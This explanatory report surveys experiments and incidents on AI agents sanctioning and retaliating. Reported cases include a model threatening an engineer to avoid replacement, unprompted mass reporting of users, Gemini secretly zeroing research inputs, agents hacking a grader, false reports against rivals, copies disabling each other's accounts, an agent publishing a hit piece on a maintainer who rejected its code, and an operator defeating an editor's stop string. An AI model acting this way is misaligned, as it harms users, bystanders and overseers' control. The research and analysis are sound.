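The most recent evidence comes from *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between August and October 2026. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, for example with one defecting and the other cooperating. Each agent could then apologize, saw whether the other had, and chose whether to cooperate or defect next. In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also offer compensation by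 taking on some of the other's penalty. If one agent had defected and left the other with a penalty of 10, it could take on 5, leaving them equal.

After one agent had defected, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not. Mistral agents apologized after the other agent had exploited them, then kept defecting even when that agent cooperated. Claude agents apologized even after both agents had cooperated.

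Two tit-for-tat players can get stuck in a chain of retaliation after one mistake. Compensation is one way for the player at fault to break the chain, though in these results it seems to work only between some models. An apology alone is a poor signal that an agent has stopped retaliating, so other agents would do better to look at what it does next.

The experiment can't show how long retaliation lasts, because each case ended after one more move. The researchers supplied the first defection themselves and never counted the compensation in later payoffs. They also paired each model only with itself, but agents on a shared platform would often meet a different model.

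### Enforcement nobody asked for

In the games, experimenters offered models a way to punish and asked whether they would use it. An agent with access to email and a computer can also decide for itself that someone deserves a sanction. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. In its section on "high-agency behavior", quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison and by VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that the model would "frequently take very bold action" in some tests, such as locking users out of systems or bulk-emailing the media and law enforcement about wrongdoing.

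This happened under narrow conditions, in which the users' wrongdoing was egregious, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". The Decoder describes one test in which the model worked for a fictional pharmaceutical company and found evidence that someone had manipulated clinical trial data. Its prompts were vague, but it sent detailed documentation to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done similar things less readily, and advised caution with instructions that invite such behavior.

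These reports are third-party punishment with much heavier sanctions than any fine in the games. A model gives up nothing by sending an email, so personal loss deters it even less than it did in Liu's experiment. Anthropic warned that the behavior could misfire if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information, in which case an innocent person could be reported to a regulator or a journalist.

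The target in these tests is the agent's own user, who can easily retaliate by cutting off its access or replacing it. Nobody seems to have tested what a model does after a user punishes it for reporting. Fortune (2025) describes a separate test of the same model, in which Anthropic placed Opus 4 in a fictional company where it learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it. The model often threatened to reveal private information about the engineer responsible. This was not counter-punishment, because the engineer was not punishing the model and the threat was meant to prevent a loss. But it shows that a model can use what it knows against a person who threatens its position. A test in which a user shuts down an agent for reporting them would show whether a model can do the same in revenge.

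Models newer than Opus 4 also intervene without permission. In research on what it calls covert sabotage, Anthropic found that some models interfered with AI research when they objected to the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of the input with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted it only when asked directly. Several other models made unauthorized changes but disclosed them.

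A secret sanction protects the enforcer from direct retaliation only until someone discovers the damage. The people affected may then blame the wrong agent or person.

### What a real test would involve

Nikiforakis's design would be easy to adapt to language-model agents. Some groups would play a public goods game with ordinary punishment, and others would play it with an added stage for punishing back. The share of sanctions that drew a reply would give q, and the size of the replies would give m. Comparing the two sets of groups would show whether models punish less when they can expect revenge. About 290 sanctions, a small number to collect from software agents, would be enough to estimate a reply rate of one in four to within 5 percentage points.

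Bin Tareaf found that changing only the order in which a prompt listed two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. An experimenter measuring counter-punishment would therefore need to test several versions of each prompt before attributing the rate to the model rather than the wording.

The models' training data may also include the human experiments. To check for this, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in a bargaining game so that rejecting low offers became profitable, and only one of the twelve models adjusted its threshold correctly. A model that recognized a counter-punishment game could likewise retaliate about a quarter of the time because human participants did so in 2008. Raising the cost of retaliation would help test this, since a model that kept retaliating at the same rate when the cost was very high would probably be repeating a familiar pattern.

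The experiments in which models could pay to punish all used old or small models. Those with recent large models, by Yao and by Ufeoshi, gave agents no separate way to sanction each other. Because most researchers have paired a model with copies of itself, there is even less evidence about what happens when agents from different companies, with different tendencies to forgive, punish each other.

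## What happens when competing AI agents police one another?

When competing AI agents can report each other for breaking rules, some report innocent rivals to get rid of them. In the main simulation of this kind, a platform that acted on every report removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones in two of three settings. Better ways of handling reports reduced the harm. No experiment has yet let a reported agent strike back at a known accuser, so researchers have observed several parts of a cycle of revenge between AI enforcers, but the full cycle is still an inference.

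### Three markets with a report button

Ye and Steinhardt built three small markets in which agents compete for votes, wins or fish.

| Setting | What an agent does each round | How it earns | Source of the norms | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Posts an advert for its product | One point per vote from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules | 16 to 64 |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as one opponent | One point if most of 5 simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage rules | 16 to 64 |
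| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | One point per fish | A United Nations code for fisheries | 4 to 20 |

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Agents could send private messages and report any other agent, at no cost, by naming it and giving a reason.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by finetuning (further training) an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with adverts, fishing or reporting. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained the good agents on good advice and secure code instead. In three other versions, they used prompts to make agents bad. One told the agents to win at all costs, another hinted that they could use the enforcement system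 to get rid of competitors, and the third told them directly to use reports for this.

At first, the platform removed any agent that anyone reported. The finetuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and in marketing and chatbots a much larger share of their reports accused agents that had done nothing wrong. Some explained why in their written reasoning, including one that decided to report an agent selling a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Zhao and Chen (2023) note in *Let's report our rivals* that social media users can also abuse the report button in their own interests, sometimes in coordinated groups.

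In the fishing setting, the same finetuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, about 11 for each of the 20 agents, but every agent may take 100. If all of them did, the lake would be empty after two rounds. Overfishing therefore hurts every agent, so even a selfish one gains by reporting the real offenders. In the other two settings, removing an honest competitor helps an agent as much as removing a dishonest one.

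These differences determined how well enforcement worked. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, it removed bad agents faster, as intended. But when the bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports there that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The agents don't seem to have calculated how much they would gain by removing a rival. If 16 agents share 64 votes equally, removing one raises each remaining agent's score from 4 to 4.27. With 64 agents, it raises the score from 1 to only 1.02. Yet the bad agents filed false reports at about the same rate in markets of both sizes. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may be worthwhile whenever it is available, or that the models may be too unsophisticated to adjust to the size of the gain. Since agents lose nothing by filing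 a report, even a tiny gain would be reason enough to file one, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The false-report figures have two weaknesses. The small language model that judged who had broken a norm was lenient. In the chatbot setting, a more expensive judge found violations by 110 of the 389 agents that the usual judge had cleared, so some reports counted as false were probably true. The chatbot agents also received a reminder to consider their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent deserved a report. All agents received it, so it can't explain why the bad ones abused reports more, but it may have raised the overall number. The main pattern still appeared when the researchers replaced Qwen with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

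### Attacks, but no revenge

None of these false reports was demonstrably counter-punishment. The agents saw a list of those the platform had removed, but never learned who had reported whom, and an agent that survived a report wasn't told that anyone had filed one. Removed agents couldn't retaliate because removal ended their part in the simulation. The experiment shows how agents attack competitors through an enforcement system, but not how they would treat an enforcer that had just punished them.

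Private messages could have filled this gap, since any agent could announce or threaten a report. Ye and Steinhardt found some hostile messages from bad agents, which they describe as rare. In marketing, some intimidated competitors or asked other agents to report a third agent. In fishing, some proposed secretly overfishing together or used threats to report competitors as leverage. Such a threat reverses the purpose of enforcement, because an agent can use it to punish others for refusing to break the rule.

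An agent that fears being reported has a reason to report first. Suppose agent A expects agent B to report it in round 5. Reporting B in the same round won't save A, because the platform processes each round's reports together and would remove both agents. A therefore has to report B in round 4. If B foresees this, it should report A in round 3, and so on back to the first round. The same backward reasoning predicts zero contributions in the public goods game. Two honest agents that distrust each other could remove each other at the first opportunity. The collapse of the fishing population looks like this, but the researchers had told those agents to dominate, so fear may have played no part.

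### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms for deciding whether the platform should act, keeping the reports and the penalty the same.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the target. |
| Checked | A small language model looks at the target's recent actions, and the platform removes the target if the checker is confident of a violation. |
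| Backfire | As in Checked, but if the checker rejects the report, the platform removes the reporter. |
| RepVote | Each reporter has a reliability score, and the platform checks the target once the scores of those reporting it add up to a threshold. |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report lowers the reporter's score by more. |

Under Checked, false reporters can still try again. If the checker wrongly upholds 1 false report in 20, and a rival files one against the same innocent agent every round, the agent has a 54 per cent chance of removal within 15 rounds, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Every report also requires a check, so flooding the platform with complaints raises its running costs.

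RepVote deals with both problems by keeping a record of each reporter. If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent files a report, the platform adds that agent's reliability to a running suspicion score for the target. The platform runs a check only when the score reaches 2/3, then updates the reliability of every agent whose report contributed and resets the score to zero. A single report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record is not.

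Agents can game this formula. If one confirmed report cancels out much of the harm of a false one, a dishonest agent can file easy, true reports to pay for false ones. EscRepVote makes this more expensive. It multiplies the penalty for false reports by a factor k, which Ye and Steinhardt set at 3, and charges k for the first false report, 2k for the next, 3k for the one after, and so on. The reliability becomes

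(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

| False reports so far | Reliability under RepVote | True reports needed to return to 2/3 | Reliability under EscRepVote | True reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

The plain rule, RepVote, is easy to exploit because two true reports always offset one false one, as the first three columns of reliability and recovery show. An agent that files 100 reports and keeps its score at 2/3 or above can include 33 false ones under RepVote but only 5 under EscRepVote. A rule that tripled the penalty without escalating it would allow 14.

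Escalation has a drawback that a 15-round simulation would hardly show. Honest reporters also make mistakes, and the formula eventually lowers the score of anyone who makes them at a steady rate. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has a reliability of 0.84 under EscRepVote after 20 reports, one of them wrong. After 200 reports its reliability is 0.54, and after 400 it is 0.38, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Under RepVote it would be about 0.95. A software agent could file 400 reports fairly quickly, so a platform that used this formula for long would end up ignoring its busiest honest enforcers unless it let old mistakes expire.

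### When the rules punish the enforcer

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the shares of rule-breakers and rule-keepers that each mechanism had removed by the end of every round. They turned these shares into a score. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and a score below 1 means it removed rule-keepers faster than rule-breakers. The table gives the scores for finetuned bad agents and for those explicitly prompted to abuse reports.

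| | Marketing, finetuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, finetuned | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, finetuned | Fishing, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

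EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent tested, including six not in the table. But small differences in score mean little, since EscRepVote scored 3.40 in marketing with finetuned agents when each setting had four simulations, compared with 2.76 here with eight.

Backfire worked better than every other mechanism against agents explicitly prompted to abuse reports, because they filed many false reports and were removed as a result. But among finetuned chatbots it scored 0.72, the lowest score in the comparison, below both random and no checks at all.

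Backfire builds counter-punishment into the rules, so the accused agent doesn't need to retaliate. The platform imposes the heaviest sanction available, removal, on the reporter. Unlike ordinary revenge, this penalty applies only when an accusation fails the check, but an honest accusation can fail too. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model as the checker to keep costs down, and it confirmed a report only when its confidence was high. If the checker wrongly rejects 1 true report in 20, an honest agent that files one every round has a 54 per cent chance of removal within 15 rounds. An innocent target faced the same risk under Checked, so Backfire shifts the burden of the checker's errors from the accused to the reporter.

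People who expect retaliation hold back. The agents in this experiment had little chance to hold back, because their instructions said only that a report might get its target banned, and they were not told which reports the checker had rejected. An honest agent under Backfire would probably have kept reporting until the platform removed it. On a real platform, operators would read the rules and might tell their agents to report only cases that were beyond doubt. That would reduce false reports but also leave many real violations unreported, just as C stays silent about A's theft in the three-person example.

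The reliability scores have less of this problem, because a false report only reduces the reporter's influence. Bad agents leave when others report them, which is slower in some settings but spares more of the agents that make an occasional mistake. In marketing, when the bad agents were prompted only to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed similar shares of rule-breakers, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of rule-keepers.

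Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their mathematical analysis covers only a lone reporter with a fixed habit of lying, not an agent that adapts to its current score or several agents that work together. Under RepVote, two agents that have each filed three false reports can still together trigger a check, since 0.33 + 0.33 reaches the threshold. Under EscRepVote, it would take seven such agents.

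### What allies add

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents that judge one another belong to groups. It simulates a scientific conference where 50 language-model agents submit papers for a limited number of places and review their competitors' papers. A reviewer may score a rival's paper honestly or two levels too low, and may give an ally's paper the top score. The organizers audit 1 per cent of dishonest reviews and suspend the reviewers for two rounds.

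A deliberately low score is much like a false report, because it harms a competitor that broke no rule. Ten of the 50 agents formed two alliances of five. The researchers ran ten rounds with each of two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash, and repeated every version five times. The table shows how often reviewers who could mark down a rival's paper did so.

| Model and rules | Alliance members | Other reviewers |
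|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, fixed limit on submissions | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek, limit depends on past scores | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, fixed limit, members count only their own papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, fixed limit on submissions | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen, limit depends on past scores | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen, fixed limit, members count only their own papers | 26% | 15% |

The instructions given to alliance members, which were to maximize the whole alliance's acceptances, explain much of their sabotage. Suppose a reviewer pushes one accepted paper out, and 40 rejected papers have an equal chance of taking its place. A reviewer with one paper among the 40 gains 0.025 acceptances on average, while a reviewer whose alliance has five gains 0.125 for the alliance at the same risk of an audit.

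Alliance members sabotaged outsiders more than other reviewers did, even when their instructions told them to count only their own papers. Under those instructions, 44 per cent of the gap remained for DeepSeek and 71 per cent for Qwen. A calculating program with the same selfish goal showed no gap. Li and colleagues conclude that membership itself makes models more hostile to outsiders. But the members' prompt still described their "informal alliance" and listed their allies' papers, so the models may have inferred that they should help the group whatever their stated goal. Either way, the result for a platform would be the same, because operators that run several agents will often tell them they are on the same side.

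No agent retaliated in this game either. Each review was a separate request to the model, and the reviewer had no information about which agents had marked down its own papers.

### Taking a rival for an attacker

The clearest example of escalation between AI agents comes from a test in which no agent had broken a rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model on a shared computer. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each model and watched the agents for four hours each time.

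Every model soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing it. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Since each was only following its own instructions, much of the fighting was retaliation for deliberate obstruction that had never happened.

How the fights ended depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents recognized that they had received conflicting instructions, apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner, so a truce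 may come only after the damage is done.

The agents were fighting over a task, and none was enforcing a norm. The fight shows that agents can mistake another agent's ordinary work for hostility and retaliate, which the reporting simulations could not test.

### How a cycle could start

Suppose agents A and B sell competing software on a marketplace, and A advertises its product as "up to 40 per cent faster". B reports the claim as deceptive. B may sincerely believe that it is, or may want A removed from the marketplace. Ye and Steinhardt's market experiments support both possibilities, since good agents sometimes filed mistaken reports and bad agents filed self-serving ones.

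A must then survive and work out who reported it. This is an inference, because no simulation has given agents that information. On a real marketplace, A might learn the reporter's identity from a notice, or it might guess, possibly wrongly.

Suppose agent B sanctions agent A, and A then reports B. Nobody has measured how often language models retaliate this way, though they do cooperate less after another player exploits them in repeated games. They can foresee retaliation. Madmoun and Lahlou quote a Mixtral agent that decided not to punish in a public goods game because doing so "may initiate a cycle of retaliation". But this was a single decision by one agent, in a round when everyone had contributed, so there was little to punish anyway.

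B is likely to treat A's report as a new offence. In the chatbot setting, one norm forbade agents from disrupting the service or the competition. A false report arguably does this, so B can report A again to enforce the rules as it understands them, and the exchange can continue even if neither agent wants revenge.

Allies can also join in. Researchers have seen agents ask others to report a third party and alliance members mark down outsiders, but never in reply to a sanction. Allies could strongly affect the damage condition, under which an exchange dies out if each sanction provokes less punishment than it inflicted. Among people, about one punishment in four drew a reply. At that rate, with replies of equal size, a quarrel between two agents would soon end. But if each side has five members, and each member has a one-in-four chance of answering a sanction against any of them, each sanction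 draws 1.25 replies on average. The damage then grows at each step, even though no agent is more likely to retaliate than before.

If agents are punished by removal, only the target's allies or its operator can continue the feud. Each successful sanction removes another agent, so the exchange must stop when too few are left. This limits the total damage, but the remaining agents may simply be those that reported first.

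### Why it could move faster than a human feud

Cheating can spread among AI agents within minutes. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to "solve" the remaining 34 problems, even though every prompt forbade cheating. Each solved problem became unavailable to the other agents, so the cheating agents got credit for problems that honest agents could no longer attempt.

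About a quarter of the agents objected, though nobody had asked them to police anyone. They warned others, boycotted the work or demanded that the organizers take away the cheats' credit. Their complaints went to a channel that nobody was watching, and they had no power to impose sanctions. The researchers suggest giving such groups graduated sanctions and ways to resolve disputes. This is speculation, but if the objectors and the cheats had been able to remove one another, 27 minutes would have been enough for many rounds of accusation, and a human moderator who checked complaints once a day would have found out far too late.

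Software agents can also impose sanctions with little effort. Reports were free and anonymous on Ye and Steinhardt's platform, so a false reporter risked nothing under the Naive and Checked mechanisms. Charging a fee for each report would discourage false ones, but it would also discourage honest agents, which gain only a small share of the benefit of removing a cheat.

Many agents may be copies of the same model and so make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Copies that misread an advert in the same way could file ten reports against one innocent agent, and a platform would be wrong to count these as independent. Operators can also replace a removed agent with a new copy under another name. Under EscRepVote, the replacement would start with a reliability of 0.67, higher than the 0.33 of an honest agent with one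 rejected report and no confirmed ones. Ye and Steinhardt kept their populations fixed, so their results don't show how well the scores would work if operators replaced removed agents.

People may forget grudges, but an operator can store every sanction its agent has received. An agent with this record could wait until its rival was vulnerable, as some students did when they saved their revenge for the last round. This too is an inference, because the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's markets could see only the last five rounds. A complete record might also calm disputes, since an agent that can look up what provoked a sanction has less reason to mistake a deserved report for an attack.

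## Has an automated agent retaliated or feuded outside the laboratory?

At least one AI agent has retaliated against a person who enforced a rule against it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. There is no well-documented case of two language-model agents feuding outside tests like Anthropic's. The longest record of programs undoing each other's work comes from Wikipedia, and researchers disagree about how much of that was conflict.

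### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, described the incident in four posts, beginning with the Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it.

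MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer with little supervision. The agent had its own blog and an account on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code. It picked a task that matplotlib had labelled a good first issue and proposed replacing a function with a faster one. By its own measurement, the change cut the running time of a small operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code, noting that the task was meant for human contributors.

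According to its own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent next searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, one with a smaller speed-up than its own. It then wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom", and linked to the post from the closed request. The log puts this step under the heading "Counterattack", and its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It mentions appealing to the other maintainers only under next steps, as something to consider if the "gatekeeping" continued.

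The agent later apologized in the discussion of its request and in a new blog post. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

### What the operator had told it

With a reader's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity and reported on The Shamblog that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could not easily keep that up by hand, so software almost certainly ran the account. The record can't rule out a one-line instruction from a person, however. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but noted that it would also be trivial to instruct one to do so.

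The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. In a statement reprinted on the Shamblog, they call the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They say they didn't order the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the bad reaction, they told it to act more professionally. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest, but the operator probably left out a "not".

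The operator also released the text file that defined the agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it is right. The file forbids being an "asshole" and leaking private information, and allows everything else. It doesn't tell the agent to attack anyone. The file also invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

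Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human did it while posing as an AI. He was the target of the attack, though he also lists the evidence against his preferred explanation. The operator is anonymous, has published no activity logs, and let the agent run for six more days.

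Even if Shambaugh is right, the operator had a large part in what happened. The file contained an instruction to push back, and the operator's short replies removed the one point at which a person might have stopped the post. The case therefore doesn't show that a language model retaliates by default. It also doesn't show which model retaliated because, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator rotated between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

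### The attack as counter-punishment

Shambaugh enforced the norm by refusing to deal with the agent. This was a mild sanction, since the agent lost only one small contribution and could still offer code elsewhere.

The agent's reply was much more severe than the act that prompted it, and different in kind. It took the agent a little computing time, but Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his own account before the agent's version could spread. He also worries that software screening job applicants will find the post and believe it. He was better prepared than most people because he knew at once that the author was an AI agent and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet.

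A small risk of such an attack could change how maintainers behave. Suppose, for illustration, that closing a request takes one minute and dealing with a public attack takes four hours. If one closure in 240 provokes an attack, the average closure takes two minutes instead of one. A volunteer could avoid the risk by leaving aggressive agents' requests unanswered. Shambaugh doesn't say that he or his colleagues became more hesitant, so deterrence is plausible here, but no one has observed it.

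The agent also attacked the enforcer's motives, as punished people often do. Shambaugh writes performance improvements himself, which made it easier for the agent to present him as a rival protecting his position.

The rule was open to dispute because it depended on who had written the code, whereas the agent insisted that only the code should matter. The maintainers had to consider their limited time as well as the quality of any one change, and a task set aside for beginners loses its purpose if software completes it. But about a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. The two sides were applying different standards of fairness, like the groups whose members benefited unequally from a project.

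Outsiders had no effective way to punish the agent. Its operator was unknown, and anyone can set up OpenClaw without registering. The software runs on private computers, so no company could switch the agent off. Damage to its reputation meant little because the operator could start again under another name. GitHub could have removed the account, but Shambaugh asked it not to, to preserve the public record. A commenter on his blog described people flooding the agent's pages with text designed to make AI models follow hidden instructions or refuse to work, but there is no sign that this stopped it. The agent stopped only after its operator came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut it down.

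The exchange never became a feud, largely because Shambaugh didn't retaliate. He explained the rule to the agent, wrote publicly about the danger, and invited the operator to contact him anonymously. He called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints under Incident 1373. He later wrote that harassment of this kind now takes little effort, is hard to trace and is effective. The two remarks are consistent if he means that it would work on someone less prepared.

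### Agents that contest a ban

A month later, another OpenClaw agent got into a dispute with Wikipedia's volunteer editors. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, wrote new articles under that name in early March 2026. Editors recognized the text as machine-written. One posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding, and another blocked the account because nobody had approved it as a bot.

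Some days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what it had been for on its talk page, where blocked users can normally still write, and the agent answered. When an editor posted the stopping string again, it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then drafted a complaint against that editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment and objecting to the insult "clanker". It asked an uninvolved editor to file the complaint because the block prevented it from doing so. An administrator responded by revoking its access to the talk page. The agent carried on at a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

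The TomWikiAssist case is weaker evidence of retaliation than the matplotlib case. In *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent called the block fair but complained about how one editor had treated it afterwards. The complaint was partly accurate, since that editor had tried to disable it. Complaining about how someone enforces a rule is closer to higher-order punishment than to revenge for the sanction. The operator was also involved. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that he called the ban an overreaction and admitted he "might have suggested" that the agent write about it.

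The case shows that a complete ban can move a dispute instead of ending it. Once the agent could no longer write on Wikipedia, it criticized the editors in places where they had no power over it.

Other agents have reacted more mildly. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected AI agent, which had ignored warnings. That account went quiet, and the editors blocked it. In September 2026, jaz (2026), one of the people running the Welsh social media server Toot Wales, complained that an agent had appealed against the suspension of its account and emailed the help line, arguing that it had done nothing the policy prohibited. An appeal like that takes up a moderator's time but doesn't punish anyone, and the only evidence for this one is a short post.

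Nobody can tell from these few cases how often agents retaliate. Journalists write about agents that retaliate and seldom about those that accept a refusal, so the published cases overstate the rate. Attacks that people don't recognize as the work of an AI agent would have the opposite effect. In November 2026, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

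### Did Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

All of these disputes were between an agent and people. The best record of automated programs acting against one another over a long period comes from Wikipedia's older bots, simple scripts that fix links, correct formatting and remove vandalism. They can't hold a conversation or form a plan, but they do undo each other's edits, which Wikipedia calls reverting.

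Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, analyzed reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. When two people reverted each other, one usually did most of the reverting, but bots tended to revert each other back and forth, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed the conflicts to poor coordination, since volunteers built the bots separately and had no formal way to settle differences between them.

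The 105 reverts are a poor measure of how quarrelsome bots are, because bots edit far more than people. In the same study, reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and reached a very different conclusion. They collected reverts between bots in seven Wikipedia editions up to the end of 2016 and checked what the bots had been doing. The table covers only encyclopedia articles.

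| Reverts between the same two bots on the same article | Number of reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no reply | 528,104 | 94.0% |
| Two, one in each direction | 25,528 | 4.5% |
| More than two | 8,304 | 1.5% |

These figures give a rough value for q, the chance of a reply. The second row contains 12,764 exchanges of two reverts each. Exchanges in the third row have at least three reverts each, so there are at most 2,768 of them. At most 2.9 per cent of first reverts therefore drew a reply on the same page, compared with about a quarter of punishments in Nikiforakis's experiments.

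When Geiger and Halfaker looked at the context of the reverts, most didn't even appear hostile. About 96 per cent came from two kinds of routine maintenance, repairing links between language editions and repairing redirects, the pages that forward a reader from one title to another. When people rename an article, bots update the redirects that point to it. If other people later restore the old title, a different bot changes the redirects back, and the database records this as one bot reverting the other. Xqbot and DarknessBot, two of the bots supposedly fighting, were running the same code for this task.

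In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved its language links to a central database, and its bot reviewers had approved Addbot to delete the old ones. The first study's method would make this cleanup look like the biggest fight in Wikipedia's history.

The two teams probably disagree about back-and-forth reverting because they counted it differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues combined all the reverts between two bots across articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each article separately. In the combined count, two bots tidying up after people rename pages could appear to be in a balanced fight because they reverted each other on thousands of different pages, even though neither ever reverted the other's revert.

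Geiger and Halfaker sorted most reverts by the short description that each bot leaves with its edits, which can be wrong. One faulty bot labelled its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting references. But even if every revert they couldn't classify and every one whose description used the word "revert" were a fight, fights would account for only 3.5 per cent of the total. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the conflict they had found had ended by 2017, because most of it involved language links that bots no longer needed to maintain.

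### How the real bot fights ended

Geiger and Halfaker found some genuine fights, which made up 1.39 per cent of the reverts between bots in English articles. In one, FrescoBot shortened links that named the same page twice, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a programming error caused CyberBot II and AnomieBOT to revert each other 41 times in four days on one page, and 396 times across 15 pages.

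Each bot restored the page to the state its program required and would have done so whoever had changed it, so neither pair was taking revenge. The result resembles the echo between two tit-for-tat players, but a bot that can only restore a link can't escalate. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, responded to a closed request by attacking a person's character.

People ended these fights quickly once they knew about them. Wikipedia requires a bot's operator to get approval for each task and to answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. When editors told CyberBot II's developer about the problem, the developer switched the bot off, fixed the error and explained what had gone wrong. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to until MJ Rathbun's operator chose to come forward.

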